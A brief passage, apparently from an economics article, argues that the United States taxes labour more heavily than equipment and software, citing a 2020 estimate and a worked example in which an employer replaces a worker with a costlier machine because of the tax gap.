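Reducing tax breaks for equipment and software may be the easiest place to start. In 2020 Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker's time is worth $16,000 a year and a machine that could replace her uses $18,000 of resources. With a 25% tax on her pay, she costs her employer $20,000, while the machine costs $18,900 with a 5% tax. The employer saves money by replacing her, even though the resources the machine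 uses are worth more than her time.
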